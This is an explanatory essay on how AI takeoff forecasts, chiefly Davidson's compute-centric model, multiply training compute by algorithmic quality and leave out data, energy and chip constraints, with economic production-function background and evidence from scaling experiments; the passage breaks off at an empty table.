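# The AI production function in takeoff forecasts: compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, and the data, energy and chip costs left out

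## What an AI production function is

An AI production function is a rule that gives an AI system's capability from the inputs used to make it. Forecasters use such rules to turn roughly measurable trends in spending, chips and research into dates for future AI systems. Many of these forecasts concern AI takeoff, which is roughly the passage from AI that can do a modest share of human mental work to AI that can do all of it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the most common rule for takeoff forecasts, which multiplies the computation in a training run by the quality of the training algorithms. This rule has no separate term for data, and it includes energy and chips only through the price of computation. Whether that simplification is harmless depends on how the inputs combine, a question economists have long studied and have standard tools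 for.

### How inputs combine

Take a delivery firm with ten vans and ten drivers. Its production function gives the number of parcels it delivers in a day for any number of vans and drivers. Suppose the firm increases only one input, hiring ten more drivers but buying no vans. If it can run an evening shift, deliveries increase, though they probably do not double. If the town allows deliveries only between nine and five, the new drivers have no vans to drive, and deliveries do not increase.

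Economists mostly describe such cases with three formulas. Write Y for output, x and z for the two inputs, and θ for a weight between 0 and 1, and leave out the constants that only set the units:

- Cobb-Douglas: Y = x^θ · z^(1−θ)
- Fixed proportions: Y = min(x, z), the smaller of the two
- Constant elasticity of substitution (CES): Y = [θ·x^ρ + (1−θ)·z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ no greater than 1

The CES formula came last. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (Biddle, 2020) traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. The other two formulas are limits of the CES formula. It becomes Cobb-Douglas as ρ approaches 0 and fixed proportions as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and negative values of ρ give the cases in between. When ρ = 1, it is a weighted sum, in which either input can fully replace the other.

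Production functions involve two kinds of elasticity. The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. It is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes, and for a power function it is the exponent. It has no units, which is convenient for AI capability, which has no natural unit either. The elasticity of substitution, σ, concerns the mix of inputs. Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, defines it by how a cost-minimising firm behaves: if vans become one percent more expensive relative to drivers, the firm cuts its vans per driver by σ percent. In the CES formula, σ = 1/(1−ρ) at every mix of inputs, which is why the formula is called "constant elasticity of substitution".

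Inputs are complements when more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, and substitutes when it can. In the CES formula, inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If z stays fixed while x grows without limit, output approaches a ceiling when σ is below 1 but has no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher. The economists Growiec and Muck argue that whether σ is above or below 1 is crucial for an economy's long-run growth.

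A small example shows how much the choice of rule affects output. Both inputs, x and z, start at 1 with equal weights, so output starts at 1 under every rule. Then z stays at 1 while x rises tenfold, and after that a thousandfold.

| Rule | σ | Output at x = 10 | Output at x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product, x·z | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Weighted sum | infinite | 5.5 | 500.5 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
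| CES with ρ = −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from the plain product, these are all averages of 10 and 1, as Bergstrom points out for the CES family in general: the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum. With σ = 0.5, output stays below 2 however large x becomes. Under Cobb-Douglas, a one percent increase in x always adds half a percent to output. Under CES with σ = 0.5, the same increase adds half a percent when x is 1 but only about 0.09 percent when x is 10.

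The plain product in the top row is a Cobb-Douglas function with both exponents set to one, and Davidson uses it for compute and algorithms. Doubling both inputs quadruples the output. A delivery firm could not achieve this, but it is more plausible for AI because one good idea improves every operation on every chip at once. However, the form also implies that if one input stops growing, growth in the other still raises output by the same proportion as before.

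Cobb-Douglas is popular largely because it fits a pattern in national economies. Under competition, it is the only form in which each input's share of income does not depend on relative prices, and the Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions* notes that American wages rose ten- or twentyfold while the income shares of capital and labour hardly changed. This is a reason to use Cobb-Douglas for capital and labour, but not to expect the same pattern for chips, algorithms and text.

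### Compute, algorithms and their product

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. A rise from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP is two OOMs. FLOP per dollar is the number of operations that a dollar buys. If a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP, for example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $100 million. Better chips raise FLOP per dollar, and more expensive chips or electricity lower it.

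Algorithmic quality is how much capability the training methods get out of each operation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls it algorithmic efficiency and defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute. Davidson calls the same quantity "software".

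Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, which is measured relative to the algorithms of a reference year. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^26 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. Because the two quantities multiply, their orders of magnitude (OOMs) add, so one OOM more compute and one OOM of algorithmic improvement give two OOMs more effective compute.

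This definition assumes that an algorithmic improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every model size. If a new method halves the compute needed for a small model but cuts it tenfold for a large one, no single number describes the method's quality, and multiplying compute by algorithmic quality is no longer well defined. Whether real improvements behave this way is an empirical question.

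### The scaling law, where data has its own term

Engineers have a production function of their own, the scaling law, which is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as the model and its training set grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, use this one for language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E, A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to training runs. This A is unrelated to the A that economists often use for algorithmic quality. E is the error that even an ideal model would make, since text is never fully predictable. The N term is the extra error from limited model size, and the D term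 is the extra error from limited training text. If α were 0.3, ten times the parameters would halve the N term and leave the D term unchanged.

So data is an input in its own right here. It is also a part of compute, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

Nearly the same amount of compute can therefore produce quite different models. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

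A forecaster can use a rule that contains only compute as long as developers have enough text. Suppose a developer has a compute budget C and can split it freely between N and D. At the best split, both error terms shrink as the same power of compute, C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the loss becomes a function of C alone. Data drops out of the formula because the developer always uses the amount that suits the model. The compute-only rule is therefore a special case of the scaling law. If D cannot grow, the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β.

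The scaling law is close to the CES form. If α and β are equal, the part of the loss above E is a power of a CES function of N and D, with σ = 1/(1+α). σ is below 1 for any positive α, so model size and data are complements. With α at 0.3, σ would be about 0.77.

The law has no variable for algorithmic quality. Ho and colleagues add it by multiplying parameters and data by separate factors that rise as methods improve, giving "effective parameters" and "effective data". If a new method doubles a model's effective parameters and multiplies its effective data by 1.5, effective compute triples. This is more detailed than a single multiplier on compute because it shows which input the new method saves.

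Loss does not directly measure the capabilities forecasters care about. To infer capabilities from loss, they need a further assumption, which the scaling law does not provide, about which tasks a model can do at a given loss or amount of effective compute.

### A different function, for research

Much confusion in this field comes from a second production function that uses many of the same words. The AI production function turns compute and algorithms into capability. The research function turns researchers and experiments into better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a typical version. With Q for algorithmic quality (they write A) and c for a constant, it is:

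rate of change of Q = c · Q^φ · F(K, H)^λ

K is the compute available for experiments, and H is the amount of thinking that human and AI researchers do. F is a CES function that combines the two into research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, so doubling the effort may yield less than twice the progress. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and a φ below 1 means that each percentage gain is harder to find than the last. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models the output of AI research more simply, as a Cobb-Douglas combination of computing capital and the number of workers.

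The word "compute" means different things in the two functions. In the AI production function, it means training compute. In the research function, it may mean compute for experiments or inference compute, which runs finished models so that they can do research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, restricts the word to inference compute and defines "effective compute" as the research labour it supplies, measured in researcher-equivalents. That quantity is sensible, but it differs from Davidson's, so a growth rate for one cannot simply be used for the other.

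Arguments about bottlenecks also confuse the AI production function with the research function. "Compute is the bottleneck" can mean that a developer lacks the chips for a larger training run, or that its researchers have more ideas than they have chips to test them. Someone may accept that capability depends on the product of compute and algorithms and still hold that experiments and researchers are strong complements. Davidson multiplies compute by software to get the size of a training run, but the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses CES functions for software research, hardware research and the production of goods. Cunningham and colleagues put data into the AI production function, and experimental and inference compute into the research function. The two functions become linked once AI systems do some of the research, because more capability then means more research effort and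 so better algorithms.

### Takeoff, and why the form matters

Definitions of takeoff vary. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, it is the period between human-level AI and AI far beyond that. Davidson measures an earlier period. It starts when AI could readily take over 20% of people's cognitive tasks, counting each task by what it was worth to the economy in 2020, and ends when AI could readily take over the rest. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies of the AI needed to replace the people. Davidson concedes that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI may already have transformed the economy.

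The length of takeoff is then roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the AI at the end of takeoff than the AI at its start. The speed is the rate at which effective compute in the largest training run grows. The research function affects the speed because it determines how fast algorithms improve. The AI production function affects both because it determines which inputs count towards the distance.

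Suppose, with invented numbers, that the end of takeoff requires a thousandfold rise in output, that effective compute grows tenfold every two years, and that another input does not grow. If the function omits that input, takeoff lasts six years. If the input enters a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, output grows at half the rate and takeoff lasts twelve years. If it enters a CES function with equal weights and σ = 0.5, output stays below twice its starting level, and takeoff cannot finish unless the other input grows.

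A record of past growth may not be enough to choose between these forms. The weighted sum, Cobb-Douglas, CES and fixed proportions all give the same output when x and z rise in step, and differ only once one input falls behind.

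## The takeoff model that multiplies compute by algorithmic quality

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model grew out of an earlier forecast, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, usually known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how many operations would have been enough to train an AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold, if algorithms had frozen at their 2020 level and researchers had then spent several years trying. Her estimate was a probability distribution based on comparisons with biological systems and on trends in machine learning. She then projected how large training runs would become, and her forecast date is the year in which the largest run reaches the required number of operations.

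The multiplication was already there in Bio Anchors. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind Davidson's summary, restates Cotra's projection as a product of three factors:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates add, just as OOMs do:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

These are continuous growth rates, so 28% a year means a factor of e^0.28, or about 1.32. Dividing a rate by 2.3 converts it to OOMs per year. In Cotra's best guess, each of the three factors doubles roughly every two and a half years, a growth rate of 28%, so effective compute grows at 84%, or 0.36 OOMs a year. Once a single run costs 1% of American GDP, spending grows by only 3% a year, and effective compute growth falls to 59%, or 0.26 OOMs a year.

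### From one threshold to two

Bio Anchors gives only one date, but measuring a takeoff requires two, so Davidson added a lower threshold. His upper threshold is AGI, defined as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. He estimates that AGI requires 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, one order of magnitude (OOM) more than Cotra's median of 10^35, because AGI is a harder target than hers. He guesses that AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10^32. The effective FLOP gap between the thresholds is therefore four OOMs, which would take 11 to 15 years to cross at Cotra's growth rates.

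Davidson admits that the evidence for four OOMs is weak, and he finds anything from one to eight plausible. Some of the evidence comes from Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT models' scores on language benchmarks. In one version, the models pass 90% on the first benchmark with about four OOMs less training compute than they need to do so on the last. Paid work is more varied than benchmark questions, so Davidson guesses about five OOMs from this comparison.

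Brain size suggests a smaller gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A model ten times larger is about 24 such steps up, or some 110 points, the distance from an IQ of 45 to 155. Training a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the compute, so the gap would be two OOMs. This extrapolates very far from a correlation among living people. It also ignores how uneven machine abilities are. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which no one with an IQ of 45 can do in their head. Early successes of this kind widen the gap because they bring its starting point forward. On the other hand, firms may find it so awkward to automate part of a job that AI does little paid work until shortly before it can do all of it, which would narrow the gap.

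### Growth from investment alone

Davidson expects spending on AI to jump once governments and companies see that AI could add trillions of dollars to output. He calls this moment "wake-up", and in his simulation it comes when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. After that, all three factors grow at new rates.

Davidson splits spending on the largest run into two factors, world spending on AI computation and the share of it that goes to that run. World spending grows at 22% a year, which the *Takeoff speeds report* derives from how fast chip makers could expand if demand were no constraint. The comparisons are loose. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, grew by 14% to 29% a year, munitions output in the Second World War grew mostly by 20% to 45%, and a new chip factory takes two to five years to build. The share going to the largest run rises much faster, until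 that run uses about a tenth of the world's computing capacity. Davidson describes this rise as a tripling every year, which would be a continuous growth rate of 110%, but gives the rate as 72%.

For FLOP per dollar and for software he uses a standard economic model of research, in which progress depends on all the research done so far:

quality = constant × (cumulative R&D)^r

Each doubling of cumulative R&D produces r doublings of quality. This restates the research function introduced earlier. If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), then r = 1/(1−φ). He estimates r by dividing the past growth of quality by the past growth of cumulative R&D.

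| | FLOP per dollar | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of quality | 28% (graphics chips, 2006–2022) | 52% (image recognition, 2012–2020) |
| Past growth of R&D | 5.4% | 20% |
| r from the record | 5.2 | about 2.5 |
| r in the best guess | 5.2 | 1.25 |
| Growth of R&D after wake-up | 17% | 25% |
| Resulting growth of quality | 88%, after a long delay | 31% |

He halves the software figure, following Cotra, because researchers get quick feedback on an image benchmark and would get much less on a system nobody has built before. The halving is a judgement call, and in the simulations he lets r for software range from 0.8 to 5.

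Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, which is about 1.7 times for software and only 1.14 times for hardware. The model also lowers r towards zero as technology approaches physical limits. Another reason hardware responds slowly is that cumulative R&D takes more than ten years to reach the new growth rate after annual spending starts growing faster. At first, FLOP per dollar therefore still doubles only about every three years.

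With all three factors combined, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year after wake-up, then by about 0.4 once the largest run's share of the world's chips reaches its ceiling. In the best-guess case, that rising share accounts for one of the four OOMs in the gap. The other sources of growth have to supply the remaining three, which takes about eight years at 0.4 a year, so growth averages 0.5 OOMs a year over the whole gap. A gap of two OOMs would take only two to three years, because the rising share would cover half of it.

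### What automation adds

So far AI has contributed nothing to its own development. To include this, Davidson borrows from economic models that divide production into many tasks, such as one by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. In the simplest version, with AI doing a fraction f of the tasks in software research, total research effort is:

effort = L^(1−f) · C^f

L is the number of human researchers, and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. If C grows at 100% a year, AI adds f × 100% to the growth of effort. The human workforce contributes up to 25%, so AI becomes the larger source of growth when f reaches about a quarter.

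This is a Cobb-Douglas function, which puts no ceiling on what AI can add, so it understates bottlenecks. The full model instead uses constant elasticity of substitution (CES) functions. Davidson's best guess for the substitution parameter ρ is −0.5, which makes the elasticity of substitution two thirds.

The effect is easiest to see with a fraction x of tasks automated and all the people moved to the rest. Each remaining task then has 1/(1−x) times as many people as before. If AI only keeps pace with them on its own tasks, output rises by that same factor. If the supply of AI is unlimited, the automated tasks drop out of the CES formula, because an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero. What remains is:

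output = (1−x)^(1/ρ) · L/(1−x) = L/(1−x)^3

Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8. Automating 20% multiplies it by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64, so the last few tasks to be automated increase output the most.

Equipment is another bottleneck, because neither people nor AI can replace it. Davidson guesses that with unlimited AGI but no additional equipment, GDP would rise about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the equivalent bottleneck is computing power for experiments.

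At each step, the simulation multiplies the three factors to get the effective compute in the largest run, and from this it works out which tasks AI can perform. It then checks whether there is enough computing power to run the AI in place of the people who do those tasks now. The newly automated tasks raise output in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, which raises all three factors for the next step. Better software makes possible both a more capable AI and more copies of it. When AI does all the software research, progress can speed up even on a fixed stock of chips if r is above 1, as it is in the best guess.

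Davidson allows that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one if it uses more compute when it runs. OpenAI found, for instance, that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best one improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks this might reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude.

The model uses none of these CES functions to represent how the AI itself is made, so a shortage of training text cannot slow the simulated takeoff, although a shortage of human researchers can.

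### The results

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, no automation | 8 years |
| Full model, no automation | 12 years |
| Full model with automation | 5 years |
| Median of the simulations | 3 years |

The estimate rises from 8 to 12 years because the full model treats investment more carefully. For example, it separates the chips made in a given year from the stock already in use, so faster production takes time to increase the total. Automation then makes the crossing about two and a half times as fast, cutting the 12 years to about 5.

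The last figure comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with parameters drawn at random from plausible ranges. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code, and according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the analysis covers 10,000 draws. The team redrew any set of parameters that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This ruled out many cases with a low AGI requirement and a wide gap, so the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which brought the median takeoff to about four years. Some draws also make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI has already sped up research by the time takeoff begins, which brings the median to about three years.

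Davidson's summary of June 2023 gives a median takeoff length of 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 and a 90th percentile of 12.5, though elsewhere in the text the 90th percentile is about 11. These numbers count only the runs that reach full automation by 2100. The median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors with the same distribution of training requirements. The undated online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045. These differences are small compared with the spread within either set of results. The assumed training requirement has a much larger effect. When Davidson lowered its median from about 10^36 to 10^31 operations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the median AGI date moved to 2033.

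If the AGI requirement is fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because AI becomes useful in research earlier.

Davidson adjusts the simulated distribution to reach his own 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 0.3, 3 and 20 years. He gives more weight to takeoffs of under a year, because progress might come in jumps that the model cannot represent. He also generally lengthens takeoff by about 30% to account for delays the model omits, including gathering data. Data therefore affects his forecast only through a rough adjustment made by eye after the simulation.

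He also tested how much each parameter affects the length of takeoff. The AGI requirement had the largest effect and the effective FLOP gap the second largest, followed by the penalty for running research in parallel and the returns to software research. The model has no parameter for electricity supply or the stock of training text, so the ranking can't be used to judge their importance, and the range from 0.8 to 12.5 years doesn't include uncertainty about them.

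### The question about omitted costs

After the summary came out, a reader in an online discussion asked Davidson how he had modelled the AI production function, which the reader thought was a task-based CES function, and how he had handled constraints such as energy, data, semiconductor and silicon costs. Davidson replied that he had used CES functions for research and GDP, but had calculated a trained AI's capability by multiplying compute by algorithmic quality. He said he had included energy, semiconductor and silicon costs only implicitly, through the trends in FLOP per dollar. He had not modelled data costs at all, which felt to him like a significant limitation.

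Davidson lists the omission of data from his model as a limitation, but leaves open whether including it would make takeoff slower or faster. Takeoff would be slower if good data and training environments take a long time to build up, and faster if developers can expand them quickly. He suggests that a fuller model might have a combined gap that developers could cross with either more compute or better data. He also notes that high-quality data, unlike compute, has no record of rapid doubling.

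### What "implicit in the trend" means

The answer about energy and chips needs more unpacking. Suppose a chip costs P dollars and performs N operations over its working life, and each operation uses e units of electricity at a price of p. Leaving buildings and staff aside:

cost per operation = P/N + e·p

FLOP per dollar is one divided by this cost. Semiconductor costs are in P, and so is silicon, since it is an ingredient of the chip. Electricity is in the other term. If s is the chip's share of the total cost, then:

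g(FLOP per dollar) = s·[g(N) − g(P)] − (1−s)·[g(e) + g(p)]

The past trend in FLOP per dollar reflects changes in chip prices, chip performance, energy efficiency and electricity prices, and extrapolating it assumes that their combined effect will stay the same. If electricity prices rose by 2% a year in the past, the forecast already includes a continued 2% rise, but it misses the difference if prices start rising by 10% a year.

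The trend in total cost can change even when the trends in its components do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip cost of an operation falls by 30% a year and the energy cost by 15%, and that chips are 80% of the total at the start. Total cost falls by 27% in the first year. After about seven years, energy makes up half the total, and total cost is falling by only 22.5% a year. A forecast that extrapolates the initial 27% rate is therefore too optimistic.

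Because Davidson ties FLOP per dollar to research spending, his method can attribute gains to research that had other causes. Suppose 3 of the 28 percentage points of past growth came from chip makers accepting lower profit margins. Davidson's r is estimated as if R&D had produced all 28 points. When R&D growth then rises from 5.4% to 17%, the model eventually scales those 3 points up to about 9, as though research had caused the lower margins.

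The data used in the *Takeoff speeds report* barely reflect energy costs, even implicitly. The report bases its best-guess r on the price and performance of graphics chips. For longer periods it uses Cotra's series, which converts a chip's speed per dollar into operations per dollar with a constant factor, assuming that chips last two years. Because the factor is constant, the series cannot capture changes in the cost of electricity relative to the price of the chip. The estimates therefore mostly follow P/N and provide little information about e·p.

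A missed price change would have a modest effect on the forecast, because the model measures growth in factors of ten (OOMs). If electricity is 20% of the cost of an operation and its price doubles, FLOP per dollar falls by a factor of 1.2, or 0.08 OOMs. At 0.5 OOMs a year, that causes a delay of about two months. If chips make up the other 80% and their price doubles, the delay is about six months. The feedback from automation would lengthen these delays somewhat. A single price rise before takeoff starts would delay its start and end by similar amounts, so AGI would arrive later but the length of takeoff would hardly change.

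A price that keeps rising slows takeoff, but usually not by much at first. If electricity prices grew 10 percentage points a year faster than before, and electricity were still 20% of the cost, effective compute would grow 2 percentage points a year more slowly. An eight-year takeoff would last about two months longer. The slowdown would increase as electricity became a larger share of the cost.

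### Where a limit on quantity differs

All of this assumes that anyone willing to pay the price can have the operations. When an input is physically scarce, the number of operations that developers can perform in a year is the smallest of three quantities:

- budget × FLOP per dollar
- chips available × operations per chip in a year
- electricity available ÷ electricity per operation

This applies the fixed-proportions rule from the delivery firm to computing. Davidson's three-factor equation contains only the first line. If electricity is the binding constraint, doubling the budget buys no more operations, and compute grows only as fast as the electricity supply and energy efficiency allow.

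A limit on electricity can affect takeoff far more than a price can. In the simple calculation without automation, effective compute grows by an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, about 0.13 of which comes from software. Suppose the electricity available for the largest run grows by only 10% a year and energy efficiency improves by 25% a year, both invented rates. Training compute then grows by 35% a year, or 0.15 OOMs, and effective compute by just under 0.29 OOMs. The four OOMs take 14 years instead of 8. If training compute stopped growing altogether, they would take about 30 years from software improvements alone.

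An economist could describe the same shortage as a price rise. Developers would bid up the price of an operation until their budgets bought only the operations available. Past trends would not include this rise, and Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* deliberately ignores price rises caused by a rush of demand. It counts real inputs, such as workers and chips. If salaries double and the number of researchers stays the same, Davidson does not want to say that research investment has doubled. He is unsure whether ignoring these price rises distorts his forecast of how much computing power there will be.

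Chips are a partial exception, because the model accounts for them more than his reply in the discussion suggests. To make the analysis manageable, he treats "dollars spent" worldwide as the number of chips and "FLOP per dollar" as the operations per chip, with the price of a chip held constant. He calls this a bold assumption. It makes the 22% growth in world spending a guess about how fast factories can expand, and he would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%. Slow factory construction can therefore lengthen takeoff in his framework. But the framework cannot show a halt in growth, such as a missing machine or material holding output flat for several years, because its chip production grows smoothly until the world spends about a tenth of its output on computing.

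The model has no such stand-in for electricity, so the simulated economy can run every chip it has paid for, regardless of the state of power stations and grids.

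## Training experiments that test the multiplication

If capability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, a better algorithm should save the same factor of compute at every scale, and the savings from separate improvements should multiply. For example, if one method saves a factor of two and another a factor of three, using both should save a factor of six. Engineers can check both predictions with training runs.

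The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old algorithm to match the new one. As training runs get larger, the part of the loss above the irreducible error E usually falls as a power of compute C:

L − E = a · C^(−α)

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and α is its steepness. Let the old algorithm have exponent α₀ and the new one α₁, with the same E for both. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives:

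compute-equivalent gain = constant × C^(α₁/α₀ − 1)

C is now the compute the new algorithm uses. If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant, as Davidson's rule requires. If the new algorithm has the steeper line, its gain increases with the size of the training run.

### Hardware to the power of software

An external reviewer of Davidson's report thought the lines do differ in steepness. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer rates this as a severe problem and proposes that effective compute is hardware raised to the power of software. The main evidence comes from speech recognition. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared two network designs, both trained on recorded voice commands to predict roughly the next tenth of a second of sound. One, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a sequence one step at a time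 and keeps a running memory. The other, a transformer, is the design behind today's language models and processes all the steps at once.

The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers, and both designs approached the same irreducible loss of about 0.306. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but halving the loss above that level takes 63.5 times as much compute for an LSTM and 33.7 times as much for a transformer.

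The ratio of the exponents is 1.18. The reviewer reads the crossing point of the two lines off the published graph as C₀ = 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which gives:

C(LSTM)/C₀ = [C(transformer)/C₀]^1.18

The transformer's gain is therefore (C/C₀)^0.18. It is 1 at the crossing and about 10 at 10^24 FLOP, which the reviewer takes as the size of current training runs. At 10^36 FLOP, Davidson's requirement for AGI, it is about 1,400. The gain grows between 10^24 and 10^36 by a factor of 10^(12 × 0.18), or about 145, which the reviewer rounds to 150. A forecaster who measured the gain at 10^24 and treated it as fixed would underestimate it by that factor at 10^36.

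Both lines would have to stay straight for more than 17 orders of magnitude beyond the crossing. The answer is also very sensitive to their steepness: lowering the transformers' exponent from 0.197 to 0.187 cuts the factor from 145 to 27. The exponents would also have to carry over from predicting sound to doing intellectual work.

Davidson's forecast depends most on an assumption about future discoveries. He counts the AGI requirement in operations of 2020 algorithms, and the leading language models of 2020 were already transformers. Their growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't bring AGI closer in his model, because the unit of measurement already includes it. The factor of 150 matters only as a guess at how much a future change of design might add. The reviewer thinks it may be reasonable to expect a change of about that size every five to ten years, and three of them would multiply to a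 factor of several million. One comparison between two designs can show that such a change is possible, but it is no evidence of how often one happens.

### The same comparison in language models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, repeated the comparison with text from the web. They trained three families of small models:

- a modern transformer, from about 1.6 to 29 million parameters
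- a "retro" transformer, which reverses four design changes made since 2017
- an LSTM, from about 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters

They separately tuned each family's learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a line through the best results at each level of compute.

The exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5, which takes a larger training run. On the published fits, an LSTM would need almost 10^18 FLOP to reach 2.5. That is probably more than any of the LSTM runs used, so the 29-fold figure depends on the LSTM's fitted line staying straight beyond the data.

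The product rule therefore fails for the move from LSTMs to transformers, and by a wider margin than in speech. The ratio of exponents is 1.39, which would turn the factor of 145 into about 45,000 in the reviewer's formula. I would not trust either number when extrapolating this far, but the direction is the same in both experiments.

The rule fits the four later design changes much better. The modern and retro lines are almost parallel, and a tenfold increase in compute would raise the modern design's gain by only about a tenth. Gundlach and colleagues also found nearly equal slopes for transformers trained with two different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters.

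Another scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the newer recipe saves, assuming Hoffmann's fitted law is correct. The two recipes perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan's group tested, but the newer one's advantage grows at larger scales. At the compute levels of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues did no training runs for this calculation, and nobody knows how many developers followed the older advice. The saving also depends on training smaller models on more text, so it isn't available to a developer who has run out of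 text.

Some improvements that Gundlach and colleagues treat as fixed may also depend on scale. They assume that a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, saves a factor of two at any size. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026, cites two later scaling studies. One puts the gain at 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20 times at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ considerably, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. The benefit of filtering out poor training text may instead shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps small runs but hurts large ones.

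In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already sorted improvements into "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent" ones. From published results, they estimated that the transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than its rivals when it appeared. They then trained small language models of about 50 and 110 million parameters, adding one change at a time, and compared how many training steps each version needed to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

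| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the first three changes as independent of compute and the last two as dependent on it, but their results fit those labels poorly. When the model roughly doubled in size, the combined gain from the "independent" changes fell by almost half, while the "dependent" changes improved but never became worthwhile. The larger model's figures for the "dependent" changes are also hard to interpret, because both versions finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain above 1 under the paper's method. All the runs stopped at 50,000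 steps, far short of the roughly 600,000 that the full-size model needs to finish learning. The experiment is some evidence that gains change with scale, but it can't show how they change over many orders of magnitude.

### Whether separate gains multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also took a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped out one component at a time, a procedure called ablation. For each version they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every version could reach.

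| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
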